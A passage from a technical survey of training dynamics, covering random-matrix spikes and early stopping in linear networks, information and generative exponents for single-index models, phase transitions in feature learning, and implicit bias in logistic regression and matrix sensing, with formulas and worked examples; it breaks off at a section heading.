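*An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) combined these formulas with the exact learning curves of linear networks. The teacher is a low-rank matrix that maps N₁ inputs to N₃ outputs, where N₃ = A·N₁ and A ≤ 1. It labels N₁ perpendicular inputs of unit length, and each output entry receives Gaussian noise of variance 1/N₁. The student is a two-layer linear network whose number of hidden units may far exceed the teacher's rank. Because the inputs are white, the student's training depends on the data only through the input–output matrix, which is the teacher plus a noise matrix.

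The noise bulk runs from 1 − √A to 1 + √A. A teacher singular value s̄ leaves a mark outside it only if s̄ > A^(1/4), and the observed singular value is then

ŝ = √((1 + s̄²)(A + s̄²)) / s̄.

The squared overlaps of the observed singular vectors with the true ones are

1 − A(1 + s̄²)/(s̄²(A + s̄²)) for the outputs,

1 − (A + s̄²)/(s̄²(1 + s̄²)) for the inputs.

Both are zero at s̄ = A^(1/4) and approach 1 for strong signals. Lampinen and Ganguli combine them into one number, O, the square root of their product. With half as many outputs as inputs (A = 0.5), the threshold is 0.84 and the bulk ends at 1.71. The table shows the values the formulas give for this case. Its last column is the lowest test error that early stopping can reach in the limit of large matrices and small initial weights.

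| True strength s̄ | Observed value ŝ | Squared overlap, outputs | Squared overlap, inputs | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.99 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 6.12 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

At s̄ = 3, O is about 0.92. Noise tilts the signal's direction by 14 degrees on the output side and 19 degrees on the input side, which has twice as many coordinates for noise to disturb. The observed strength is 3.25 instead of 3, because noise inflates every singular value that escapes the bulk. At s̄ = 1, just above the threshold, the signal stands outside the bulk, but learning it removes only 8% of the test error.

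### The learning wave and the best time to stop

Suppose that every singular value of the student starts at ε. Each then follows the logistic curve of the previous section, with the observed ŝ as its strength, and reaches half its final size at

t = (τ/(2ŝ)) ln(ŝ/ε − 1).

Here τ is again the inverse of the learning rate. The student learns large singular values first, and Lampinen and Ganguli describe this as a wave that sweeps down the spectrum. The wave passes the strong signals, crosses the gap, and then enters the bulk, where the student begins to fit noise. For s̄ = 3 and ε = 0.001, the student has half learned the signal at 1.24τ and the top of the bulk at 2.18τ.

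The best time to stop lies in between. They measure test error against the teacher's noise-free outputs and scale it so that predicting zero gives an error of 1. While the noise modes are still negligible, a student whose signal mode has size s has the test error

(s² − 2ss̄O + s̄²)/s̄².

This error is lowest at s = s̄O, where it equals 1 − O². In the example, the best s is 2.75, which the student reaches at 1.51τ, and the error there is 0.16. The number of hidden units does not appear in this result, so Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that bounds on test error based only on a network's size must be very loose.

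A smaller initialization ε separates the signal from the noise more cleanly. At the best stopping time, the noise mode at the top of the bulk has grown to 0.16 if ε is 0.001, but only to 0.006 if ε is 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the signal's growth rate to the noise's is fixed, so the signal gains a larger lead when both start smaller and have further to grow.

A student with enough hidden units, trained to the end, reproduces the noisy input–output matrix exactly, so its error is the total squared size of the noise divided by that of the signal. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, this is 50/9, or about 5.6, far worse than predicting zero. The student's leading direction is no worse than before, and almost all of the added error comes from the 49 noise directions that have grown beside it.

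### Random starts, real networks and a better algorithm

These curves are exact for a student whose singular vectors match those of the data from the start, but a randomly initialized student has to learn them. Lampinen and Ganguli trained students with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs on teachers of rank 1 and rank 3. Randomly initialized students followed nearly the same curves with a small delay, most visible late in training, and reached almost exactly the same lowest test error.

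The delay was much longer with three hidden layers. The directions there finished aligning only at about the time the singular values grew, so we can't assume that alignment comes long before growth at every depth. Stronger modes aligned sooner. The mode with singular value 2 took about as long to align in a rank-1 task as it did alongside two stronger modes.

The same theory explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than structured data. Replacing the outputs with random numbers of equal variance spreads the signal's strength over all modes. In the example above, the largest singular value falls from 3.25 to about 1.85, and the student reaches the halfway point of its first mode at 2.03τ instead of 1.24τ.

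More data strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli find that with P ≥ N₁ examples and equally many inputs and outputs (A = 1), the lowest test error depends on the signal strength s̄ only through s̄√(P/N₁). The threshold is then 1, so a signal of strength 0.5 needs roughly 4N₁ examples before any of it becomes visible.

Training on a related task can also raise a signal above the threshold. Suppose two tasks of equal strength s̄ use the same inputs, and their input directions have overlap q. Training one network on both gives a shared mode of strength s̄√(1 + q). If A = 0.5 for each task, the combined problem has as many outputs as inputs, so its threshold is 1. Two tasks of strength 0.8 both stay hidden when trained separately. When they are trained together, the shared mode has strength 1.13 and emerges if they depend on the same input direction (q = 1), but with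 q = 0.3 its strength is only 0.91 and it stays hidden. For a task that is already strong, joint training helps only if the other task is very well aligned with it. Otherwise, joint training makes the two input directions harder to distinguish.

With several signals, it is possible to improve on early stopping, because each signal mode has its own ideal size, s̄O, but gradient descent has only one stopping time for all of them. By the time it has learned a weak signal, a stronger one has grown past its ideal size. At s̄ = 3, for example, a mode that grows from 2.75 to its full 3.25 adds 0.027 to the error. Lampinen and Ganguli propose computing the singular values directly, discarding those inside the bulk, and shrinking each of the others to s̄O, which can be computed from ŝ with the formulas above. This matches the best early stopping for a rank-1 teacher and is provably at least as good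 with several signals. It corrects the amplitudes but keeps the observed directions, so the tilt remains.

Nonlinear students with leaky ReLU units also showed early drops in error, then a plateau, then overfitting, but they began to overfit earlier than the linear students. Lampinen and Ganguli suspect that learning strong signal modes can help a nonlinear network learn noise as well (the noise can "stow away" on them), whereas learning one mode in a linear network does not help it learn perpendicular ones.

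### Noise slows alignment as well as limiting it

Lampinen and Ganguli's formulas describe the final directions exactly but treat the path toward them only by simulation. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, solved the path for a symmetric matrix

M = vvᵀ + H/√R,

where v is a hidden unit vector, H is symmetric noise with entries of variance 1/n, and R is the signal-to-noise ratio. They follow gradient flow for a vector of fixed length, which is Oja's equation with a noisy matrix, so the weights turn as in the common model with one column.

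For a starting overlap α > 0 that stays fixed as n grows, they prove an explicit formula for the overlap at every time. In the long run it tends to √(1 − 1/R) if R > 1 and to zero otherwise. At R = 4, for instance, the squared overlap can't stay above 0.75. The final approach to the limit has the exponential rate

(1 − 1/√R)².

The square (1 − 1/√R)² is the eigenvalue gap between the spike, at 1 + 1/R, and the upper end of the bulk, at 2/√R. At R = 4 the gap is 0.25, compared with 1 for noise-free data. At R = 1 the gap is zero, and the overlap decays only as time^(−1/4).

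Noise slows alignment from a random start less than expected from the gap, because few noise eigenvalues lie near the edge of the bulk. In 10,000 dimensions with R = 4, a vector that starts at a typical random point has half of its squared length along the leading eigenvector at about time 9.2, twice the 4.6 for noise-free data.

The overlap can also be higher during training than at the end. Bodin and Macris find that when training starts from α = 0.5, the overlap rises to a peak and then falls to its limit, so stopping early gives a better estimate of v. This start contains information about v that the noisy matrix does not, and gradient flow gradually replaces that information with the leading eigenvector. The peak fades as α approaches zero. The theorem does not cover a random start, which has an overlap of about 1/√n, so this result gives no reason to expect a peak in ordinary training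 from scratch.

### Signals that emerge and sink back

With white inputs, a spike that has left the bulk stays outside it, and stopping early only keeps the noise modes small. With inputs of unequal variance, the spike itself can disappear. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows this disappearance for a single layer of weights trained on a rank-one teacher with noisy targets, where the input matrix has only two distinct singular values, 1 and a smaller number b.

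Along an input direction with singular value b, the weights have completed a fraction 1 − e^(−b²t) of their path at time t, and the noise they have absorbed is proportional to

(1 − e^(−b²t))/b.

The weights along low-variance directions therefore converge later and end up with more noise. With b = 0.1, the weights along the high-variance directions have almost converged by time 5, while those along the low-variance directions have moved only 5% of the way and picked up noise of relative size 0.5. By time 500 this noise has grown to 9.9, ten times the noise in the high-variance directions. The teacher is thus visible early through the high-variance directions, but the growing noise in the low-variance directions later widens the bulk until the spike no longer stands out from it.

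Coeurdoux and colleagues derive an equation for the position of the spike and, from it, the weakest signal that is detectable at each time. This threshold only falls during training when the variances are equal, but for b = 0.1 it falls and then rises. In that case, a weak signal never emerges, a strong one emerges and stays, and one of intermediate strength is visible only for a limited period. In simulations with matrices of size 500, the signal from a teacher of strength 6 emerged and later disappeared. They state the three-way classification as a conjecture because they could prove the shape of the threshold curve only for nearly equal variances and have numerical evidence for the rest.

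Within the period of visibility, the leading eigenvector's overlap with the teacher rose to a single peak in all the experiments, and that peak is the natural time to stop training. With as many samples as input dimensions, a teacher weaker than 1.69 is not visible at any stopping time, and this minimum strength rises to about 41 when there is only one sample per hundred dimensions.

The effect also occurs with more than two input variances. When the variances followed a power law, the outliers from teachers of strength 2 and 3 appeared and then vanished, while the outlier from a teacher of strength 10 remained. In a two-layer tanh network, an outlier aligned with the teacher left the bulk of each weight matrix at the same time, and both outliers later returned to the bulk.

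### When the initial weights are the noise

Even with unlimited clean data, a trained weight matrix contains noise, because it still contains its random starting values. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve the simplest case, a single linear layer with a rank-one teacher W* of strength 1. Gradient descent with step size η gives

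W after t steps = (1 − η)ᵗ W₀ + [1 − (1 − η)ᵗ] W*.

The random part shrinks while the signal grows, so for any η between 0 and 1 the spike eventually leaves the bulk. If W₀ has r times as many rows as columns and its entries have variance σ² divided by the number of columns, this happens at step

ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ) / (−ln(1 − η)).

For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the spike emerges after about 61 steps at η = 0.01 and after 6 steps at η = 0.1. A single step is enough if η exceeds 0.46. By step 200 at η = 0.01, Park and colleagues' formula gives a squared overlap of about 0.99 between the leading direction and the teacher's output direction.

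This process differs from early alignment in the common model. The gradient of a single layer does not vanish at small weights, so the signal does not have to grow exponentially from a tiny initial value, and the time before the spike appears depends on the shape of the matrix but not on the dimension. The loss can also fall substantially during alignment. Each step multiplies it by (1 − η)², and for σ = 1 it has already fallen by 70% when the spike appears. The spike appears while the loss is still close to its starting value only if σ is small.

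Finite data brings back the first kind of noise. With as many examples as input dimensions, Park and colleagues find that the spike is visible after one step only for a limited range of step sizes, because a larger step also enlarges the bulk. For real tasks, where the teacher is unknown, they propose comparing the leading eigenvectors from runs with different random starting weights. If these agree, the data determined the direction, rather than the starting weights.

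The classical formulas require signal and noise to be independent, but in a deep network the initial weights influence which directions training adds. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives a condition for spikes that depend on the initial weights, which gives the time at which the first outlier leaves the bulk. Its predictions matched convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The bulk stayed in place, and the outliers moved in similar ways at widths from 256 to 2,048. In tasks with very many outputs, such as language modelling or ImageNet classification, training reshaped the whole bulk instead. The model of a few spikes and fixed noise therefore suits problems with few outputs.

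### Spikes without signal

An outlier in a weight matrix does not necessarily mean that the network has found the signal. Coeurdoux and colleagues showed this in a one-layer attention model. Its value matrix, which affects the output linearly, developed a temporary spike along the teacher. Its key matrix also developed outliers, but they were orthogonal to the teacher.

Demir and Doğan (2026) explain in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* how training can create such spikes in a two-layer network. The target depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input, and stochastic gradient descent uses a fresh example at each step. They split each hidden unit's weights into a part inside the signal directions and a part perpendicular to them. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to every unit's weights, so the perpendicular parts all receive multiples of the same vector, the part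 of the input that doesn't affect the target. These multiples are not independent, because they all depend on the same prediction error, which depends on the signal. The resulting similarities between units accumulate, and the Gram matrix of the perpendicular weights develops spikes.

With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue of this Gram matrix reached about 63, while the initial bulk ended at 4. Divided by the number of hidden units, this eigenvalue was only 5.5% of the average squared length of the perpendicular weights, but 40% of the average squared length of the weights in the signal direction. Halving the size of the problem roughly halved the eigenvalue, so its value per hidden unit stayed nearly constant rather than shrinking as the network grew.

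These spikes can harm predictions. If the hidden units respond independently to the irrelevant part of an input, their fluctuations largely cancel when the output layer averages them. A spike makes the units fluctuate together. Demir and Doğan isolate the resulting term in the test error, using an approximate model of the trained network. The term is never negative, and is positive whenever the output weights, adjusted for the slopes of the units, overlap with the spike.

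They then trained a network of 300 ReLU units on 300 inputs while freezing the directions of the perpendicular weights. The test error was lower than with ordinary training, although the signal weights grew at a similar rate in both. Freezing the directions also stopped the perpendicular weights from growing longer, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the spikes. It also requires knowing the signal directions in advance, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a training method. Next, they fixed the perpendicular weights' lengths as well and forced the signal weights to be proportional to the output weights. This left 301 trainable numbers instead of 90,300, and the test error hardly changed.

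## Finding one hidden direction in a nonlinear model (from 2020)

In the linear models above, the weights along a signal direction grow exponentially from the first step, so a random start in d dimensions delays alignment only by a time of order ln d. A nonlinear target can make the delay much longer. The simplest case has one hidden direction, a unit vector v, and labels

y = g(v·x) + noise,

where g is a fixed function and x holds d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Suppose that the learner knows g and predicts g(w·x) with a unit vector w. The squared error, averaged over all possible data, then depends on w only through the overlap m = w·v.

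Ben Arous and colleagues showed that a single integer largely determines how much data online stochastic gradient descent needs for this problem. They expand the average loss in powers of m around m = 0, where almost all random starts lie. The information exponent k is the lowest power of m, above the constant term, that has a nonzero coefficient. (From here on, k no longer denotes the width of U.)

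For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials make k easy to find. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, each divided by a constant that makes its mean square 1. If hⱼ is the polynomial of degree j, the average of hⱼ(w·x)hⱼ(v·x) is mʲ, and products of different degrees average to zero. Writing g as a sum of terms uⱼhⱼ therefore turns the average loss into

2 Σ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ) + a constant.

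So k is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 with uⱼ ≠ 0. The identity, the sigmoid and the ReLU function max(z, 0) all have k = 1. The functions z² and |z| have k = 2. They occur in phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. A small change to g can change k. For example, z³ has k = 1, but z³ − 3z has k = 3 because subtracting 3z removes the linear part.

### Escaping from a random start

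With unlimited data and very small steps, the overlap follows

dm/dt = (1 − m²) · 2 Σ j uⱼ² m^(j−1).

No term of the sum is negative for m ≥ 0, and 1 − m² is at least ¾ for m up to ½. In this range, keeping only the term with j = k gives

dm/dt ≥ c·m^(k−1), with c = (3/2)k uₖ².

Solving this inequality yields a lower bound on alignment. The overlap is at least m₀ + ct for k = 1 and at least m₀e^(ct) for k = 2. For k ≥ 3 it is at least

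[m₀^(−(k−2)) − (k−2)ct]^(−1/(k−2)),

and each bound holds until m reaches ½. With a typical start of m₀ = 1/√d, the time to get there is at most about ln(d)/(2c) for k = 2, √d/c for k = 3 and d/(2c) for k = 4. The table gives the values in units of 1/c.

| k | Example of g(z) | Time to overlap ½, d = 10,000 | Time to overlap ½, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | z² | 3.9 | 6.2 |
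| 3 | z³ − 3z | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4,998 | 499,998 |

These times are close to the true ones, since the actual growth rate near m = 0 is only a third higher than c·m^(k−1).

For k ≥ 3, the overlap stays tiny for nearly all of the time. With k = 3 and d = 10,000, it takes half of the 98 time units to double from 0.01 to 0.02, and only the last 8 to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. An unlucky start also delays learning more than in the linear models. If m₀ is only a tenth of 1/√d, the time increases by 2.3 units for k = 2, but it grows about tenfold for k = 3 and a hundredfold for k = 4.

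If k is odd and at least 3, the start must also lie on the correct side, with m₀ > 0, because the drift c·m^(k−1) is positive on both sides of zero but vanishes at zero. From m₀ = −0.01 with k = 3, the overlap follows −1/(100 + ct), which rises toward zero more and more slowly and never crosses it. With k = 1, the drift does not vanish at zero, so the overlap can cross. With even k, the drift points away from zero on both sides, so the weights align with v or with −v. Either direction works for an even function such as z², which gives the same labels for both. A random start has m₀ > 0 with probability one half, and Ben Arous and colleagues state their theorems for such starts.

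If the learner doesn't know g and uses another function σ, the product of the two functions' coefficients replaces uⱼ². A negative leading product pushes the overlap back to zero, and training fails. Training may also achieve weak recovery without reaching full recovery. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, so the overlap leaves zero but settles at 1/√2 (about 0.71).

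### Sampling noise and the step size

Online training replaces the average loss with the loss on one fresh example. Each step moves w by −η times the gradient, then rescales w to length 1. The signal adds about ηc·m^(k−1) to the overlap per step, while the randomness of the example causes a random change of order η, however small m is. For k = 3 and m = 0.01, the signal's contribution is on the order of a ten-thousandth of the random change.

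The signal can still win because its contributions all have the same sign. Over n steps they add up in proportion to n, while the independent random contributions add up to only about η√n. To keep this noise from drowning the initial overlap of 1/√d, the step size must satisfy

η ≲ 1/√(nd),

where ≲ leaves out constant factors.

The rescaling imposes the same limit on η. The gradient on one example has a squared length of order d, nearly all of it perpendicular to v. A step therefore lengthens w by a fraction of about η²d/2, and the rescaling shrinks the overlap by this fraction. Over n steps, the total shrinkage stays moderate only if nη²d is bounded, which again requires η ≲ 1/√(nd).

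This limit determines the sample size. For k ≥ 3, the escape takes a time of order d^((k−2)/2), and n steps cover a time of ηn. With the largest allowed step, ηn = √(n/d), and setting the two equal gives

n ≈ d^(k−1) and η ≈ d^(−k/2).

For d = 10,000, this means about 10⁸ examples with steps of 10⁻⁶ for k = 3, and 10¹² examples with steps of 10⁻⁸ for k = 4. The same calculation gives n ≈ d for k = 1 and the d(ln d)² from the opening section for k = 2. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that w converges to v if n is much larger than these values, multiplied by (log d)² when k ≥ 3.

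After weak recovery, raising the overlap from a small constant to nearly 1 takes a number of examples proportional to d for any k. For k ≥ 2, training therefore uses almost all of its data to reach a first noticeable overlap. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the overlap was negligible for most of both runs. When training started with an overlap of 0.5, it aligned quickly for both functions, in runs of 1.5 million examples.

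### Which algorithms the limits cover

The matching impossibility theorem covers the algorithm just described, with single-example updates on the unit sphere, a random start, and each example used once. For step sizes η up to order 1/d, it rules out weak recovery with far fewer than d examples when k = 1 and far fewer than d log d when k = 2. For k ≥ 3, it rules out weak recovery with far fewer than d^(k−1) examples, provided that η is at most of order 1/√(nd). If η may be as large as order 1/d, the argument of Ben Arous and colleagues rules out success only up to about d^(k/2) examples. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this lowers the bound from a hundred million examples to a million.

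Another limit applies to any algorithm that learns from correlational statistical queries. Such an algorithm chooses functions h and receives the average of y·h(x), with a small error, instead of individual examples. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, recall that the best such algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples for k ≥ 2, and that online training on a smoothed loss achieves this. The d^(k−1) limit is thus specific to plain online training. Stochastic gradient descent fits the query framework only heuristically, so the query limit does not strictly apply to it. When the network's output is small, the gradient of the squared error contains the label only as y times a function of x, which resembles a correlational query. The resemblance ends once an algorithm can use y², y³ or other functions of the label.

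### Changing the labels

Suppose g(z) = z³ − 3z, which has information exponent k = 3. Training on y² instead of y reduces the exponent to 2, because g² has a nonzero z² − 1 component. Training on y³ reduces it to 1, because g³ has a nonzero linear component. The generative exponent s is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve, and it never exceeds k.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines s equivalently as the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which knowing y changes the expected value of hⱼ(v·x). If g is a polynomial, s is 2 when g is even and 1 otherwise, no matter how large k is. Values of s above 2 require special functions such as z²exp(−z²), which has s = 4.

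A network can transform labels without anyone choosing the transformation if it takes two gradient steps on the same example. The first step, with learning rate η₁, changes w·x by about η₁d·yσ′(w·x), since ‖x‖² is close to d. The second gradient multiplies y by σ′ at this shifted point, which also depends on y, so expanding the gradient produces terms in y², y³ and so on. For polynomial targets, reusing examples this way reduces the required sample size to roughly d, up to logarithmic factors, if the activation function and learning rates are suitable.

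For s ≥ 3, transforming the labels is not enough to reach the best possible sample size. Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing the signal in the gradient with the noise. At a random start, the average gradient has a component of order d^(−(s−1)/2) along v, while averaging over n examples leaves noise of length about √(d/n). The gradient is better aligned with v than a random vector only if n exceeds about d^(s−1). For s ≥ 2, the known limit for general statistical queries, which allow any function of x and y, is d^(s/2). At s = 4 and d = 10,000, these thresholds are 10¹² and 10⁸ examples.

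Their own method matches the lower value up to logarithmic factors for every s. At each step it averages gradients computed at many randomly perturbed copies of w, which cancels much of the noise. In simulations on z²exp(−z²) with d between 37 and 122, the number of examples needed for a given overlap grew roughly as d², as predicted. Choosing a suitable activation and update for the method requires knowing s. The d^(s/2) limit strictly concerns detecting that a signal exists, and Chen and colleagues make the usual assumption that finding the direction is at least as hard.

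### A learning rate that switches the regime

Reusing data does not guarantee the better exponent. Gradient flow on a fixed data set reuses every example continuously, but Tsiolis and colleagues note that its best sample guarantees still depend on k. They attribute the difference to the learning rate. In the two-step update above, the y² term has a factor of η₁d, so it vanishes as η₁ shrinks.

They also construct a method in which each example serves for one update of each layer. The network has an output weight a and a hidden direction w. For each new example, the method first changes a by η₂yσ(w·x), where η₂ is the output layer's learning rate, and then uses the new value in the update of w. The update of w now contains y² multiplied by η₂. For g(z) = σ(z) = z³ − 3z, suitably normalised, the number of examples needed is about

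min(d², d/η₂²),

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, any η₂ below 0.01 requires on the order of 10⁸ examples. Raising η₂ to 0.1 reduces this to 10⁶, and raising it to 1 reduces it to 10⁴. In a simulation with d = 50, the required number likewise stayed constant up to a critical η₂ and then fell as 1/η₂².

The theorem proves that this many steps are enough and that fewer are not. It assumes polynomial activations, leading terms with the correct sign, and the largest stable step size for w. The target overlap is 1 divided by a power of log d, slightly less than weak recovery usually requires. The learning rate that matters is the one for the extra step. In plain online training, which takes one step per example, the label enters the update only as y, so changing η never replaces k by s.

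### A critical number of examples per dimension

The results so far give powers of d but not the factors in front. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compute such a factor for ordinary gradient descent that uses all n examples at every step. They let n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d, and consider targets with directions along which x is uncorrelated with every function of the label. For a single direction v, this means that v·x has mean zero given y, as in phase retrieval, where y = (v·x)².

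In a first phase, any fixed number of steps leaves the overlap with v close to zero in high dimensions. The weights still move, because they begin to fit peculiarities of the training data. What happens next depends on the Hessian of the loss. For a single neuron it has the form

(1/n) Σ qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the number qᵢ depends on the label and the current prediction for example i. Like the noisy matrices of the previous section, it has a bulk of eigenvalues and possibly a few outliers. If n/d exceeds a threshold, a negative outlier appears below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a nonvanishing overlap with v. Moving in that direction lowers the loss at an increasing rate. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap.

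Classical formulas for outliers don't apply directly, because the qᵢ depend on weights trained on the same data. Montanari and Wang handle this by separating the part of the data that has influenced training from the rest. After t steps, training has used only a few linear combinations of the inputs, and the rest behaves like fresh Gaussian noise.

For noiseless phase retrieval, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension for a neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and about 3.6 for one with a bounded activation that is quadratic near zero. The best spectral algorithm needs only 0.5. In 10,000 dimensions, the GeLU neuron needs about 60,000 examples, while the best spectral algorithm needs 5,000. In effect, gradient descent sets the weights qᵢ, and the weights it sets are worse than the optimal ones. The first phase of training makes them even worse, raising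 the GeLU threshold from 4.35 at the random start to 5.85 after ten steps.

Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials for each sample size in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. The share of runs that reached an overlap of ½ jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted thresholds. They have proved when the outlier appears, but not that gradient descent then follows it. Following it would take a time of order log d, and their theorems cover only a fixed number of steps. They present the link between the outlier and gradient descent's success as a hypothesis with numerical support.

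The hypothesis would also explain a form of grokking, in which the test error stays high long after the training error has fallen and then drops. Just above the threshold, the outlier lies close to the bulk, so escape is slow. With d = 5,000, the overlap never rose at n/d = 5. At n/d = 10 it rose only after about 300 steps, long after the training error had fallen, and at n/d = 15 it rose after about 100 steps. At n/d = 50, the neuron learned so quickly that the gap between test and training error was negligible.

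### Inputs with unequal variances

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In 2023, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues showed in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that the hidden direction is easier to find when it is also the direction of largest variance, but only with a suitable algorithm. They give the inputs a spike, a direction in which the variance is 1 + κ times the variance in every other direction, and rescale the inputs as a whole.

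The first theorem is negative. Suppose the spike points exactly along v, the information exponent is k > 2, and κ lies between a constant and order d^((k−2)/(k−1)), which is 100 for k = 3 and d = 10,000. Then, with probability at least 0.99, a ReLU neuron of fixed length keeps a negligible overlap with v at all times, even with unlimited data. The cause is the average squared prediction, a term in the squared error that does not involve the label. This term is the same for every direction of w when the variances are equal, but a spike makes it grow as w turns toward v, which pushes w away. Only a very strong spike, with κ of order d, overcomes this.

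Dividing w·x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes the harmful term. If the spike is strong enough and close enough to v, slightly more than d³ examples are then enough for any k. The known guarantee for gradient flow with equal variances is about d^k examples for k ≥ 3, so the gain is large when k is high. Also multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance reduces the number further, to slightly more than d. Weak or poorly aligned spikes bring no improvement.

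A spike perpendicular to v is harmful. Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, analyse phase retrieval with an over-parameterised quadratic network, unlimited data, and an irrelevant direction of variance 1 + λ. From a small start that treats all directions equally, the Gram matrix has a weight a on the signal, b on the spike and c on each other direction. Early in training, their equations reduce to

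da/dt ≈ 24a, db/dt ≈ 8(1 + λ)b, dc/dt ≈ 8c.

The spike outgrows the signal whenever λ exceeds 2. The spike stops growing when (1 + λ)b reaches about ⅓, because its contribution to the predictions is then too large. The signal keeps growing until it dominates.

In an approximate solution of the equations with d = 300, λ = 10 and an initial Gram matrix of I/30,000, the cosine between the Gram matrix and its target falls from 0.058 to about 0.01 by time 0.09, even though the signal weight grows throughout. The cosine later rises, but the signal weight doesn't overtake the spike weight until around time 0.3.

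The spike also limits the step size. Braun and colleagues prove eventual alignment for η up to 1/(16(1 + λ)), so the number of steps in their guarantee grows in proportion to λ log d. A spectral method, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser described above, increases all three weights at the same rate per step and avoids the setback. In experiments with finite batches and a strong spike, plain gradient descent failed to align within 1,000 steps even at moderately large step sizes. When the inputs had many different variances and the signal lay in a direction with one of the smallest, gradient descent's alignment stayed near zero throughout training.

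### A least time for logistic regression

Classification can delay alignment for a different reason, which is that the gradient shrinks as training succeeds. One example is a linear classifier w·x trained on data with labels ±1 that some direction separates perfectly. The max-margin direction u* maximizes the distance from the boundary to the closest example, and γ is that maximum distance. The data determine u*, so it need not be a planted signal, but we can still ask how fast w turns toward it.

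*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* answers this for inputs of length at most 1 and the exponential loss, which averages e^(−y(w·x)) over the examples. The gradient is never longer than the loss L, so w turns at a rate of at most L/‖w‖. The loss falls at least as fast as about 1/(γ²t), and the length ‖w‖ grows at least as fast as about ln(γ²t). The turning rate is therefore at most about 1/(γ²t ln t), whose integral grows only as ln ln t. If V = 1 − cos θ measures the misalignment, where θ is the angle between w and u*, the theorem states that

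V(t) ≥ V(0) − C − (2/γ²)√V(0) · ln ln(1/L(0) + γ²t),

with a constant C that depends on the problem. The least time to reach a given V is thus a double exponential of the required reduction. For gradient descent with steps of size η, the least number of steps is this time divided by η.

A companion theorem guarantees alignment within a time of the same double-exponential form, but only up to a cosine of about γ, or √γ for favourable data. The constants in the two theorems differ greatly. At γ = 0.1 and V(0) = 1, the factor in front of the double logarithm is 200, so the lower bound stops excluding perfect alignment once the double logarithm has risen by 0.005. At γ = 0.5, the guarantee's explicit formula for a sufficient time to get from V = 1 to V = 0.6 gives a value above 10¹⁸⁰, whereas the weights in the paper's simulations align early in training.

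For the logistic loss itself, the alignment guarantee is proved, but the minimum time needed for alignment is not. Both theorems also require a small step size, at most a constant times γ², and do not establish whether larger steps would align the weights sooner.

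## Recovering a matrix from few measurements (from 2017)

The common model assumes that every entry of M is known. In matrix sensing, the learner knows only m numbers,

yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩ for i = 1, …, m,

where the Aᵢ are given symmetric matrices and ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so with fewer measurements than that, infinitely many symmetric matrices fit the data. The model is again UUᵀ, and k once more denotes the width of U and r the rank of M. Gradient descent minimises

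(1/4m) Σ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩)².

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, asked which solution gradient descent finds. In one experiment, they took 300 random measurements of M, a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 with 1,275 free entries. They gave U up to 50 columns, so the model could represent any positive semidefinite matrix. Nothing in the loss favoured low rank, yet gradient descent from small weights with small steps came close to M. Gradient descent directly on the matrix entries also fitted the measurements, but reconstructed M much less accurately.

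The solutions also had small nuclear norms, even with only 25 measurements, too few to recover M. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that with full width, as the step size and the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. In that case gradient flow gives

UUᵀ = e^S U₀U₀ᵀ e^S,

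where S is a weighted sum of the Aᵢ that changes during training. If U₀ is tiny, S has to become very large before the model can fit the data, and then the top eigenvectors of S dominate. Random measurement matrices don't commute, so this formula fails for them. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi report that later work found exceptions to the conjecture. They also cite evidence that gradient flow from infinitesimal weights follows a procedure that keeps the rank low, the "greedy low-rank learning" of *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020).

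### Restricted isometry

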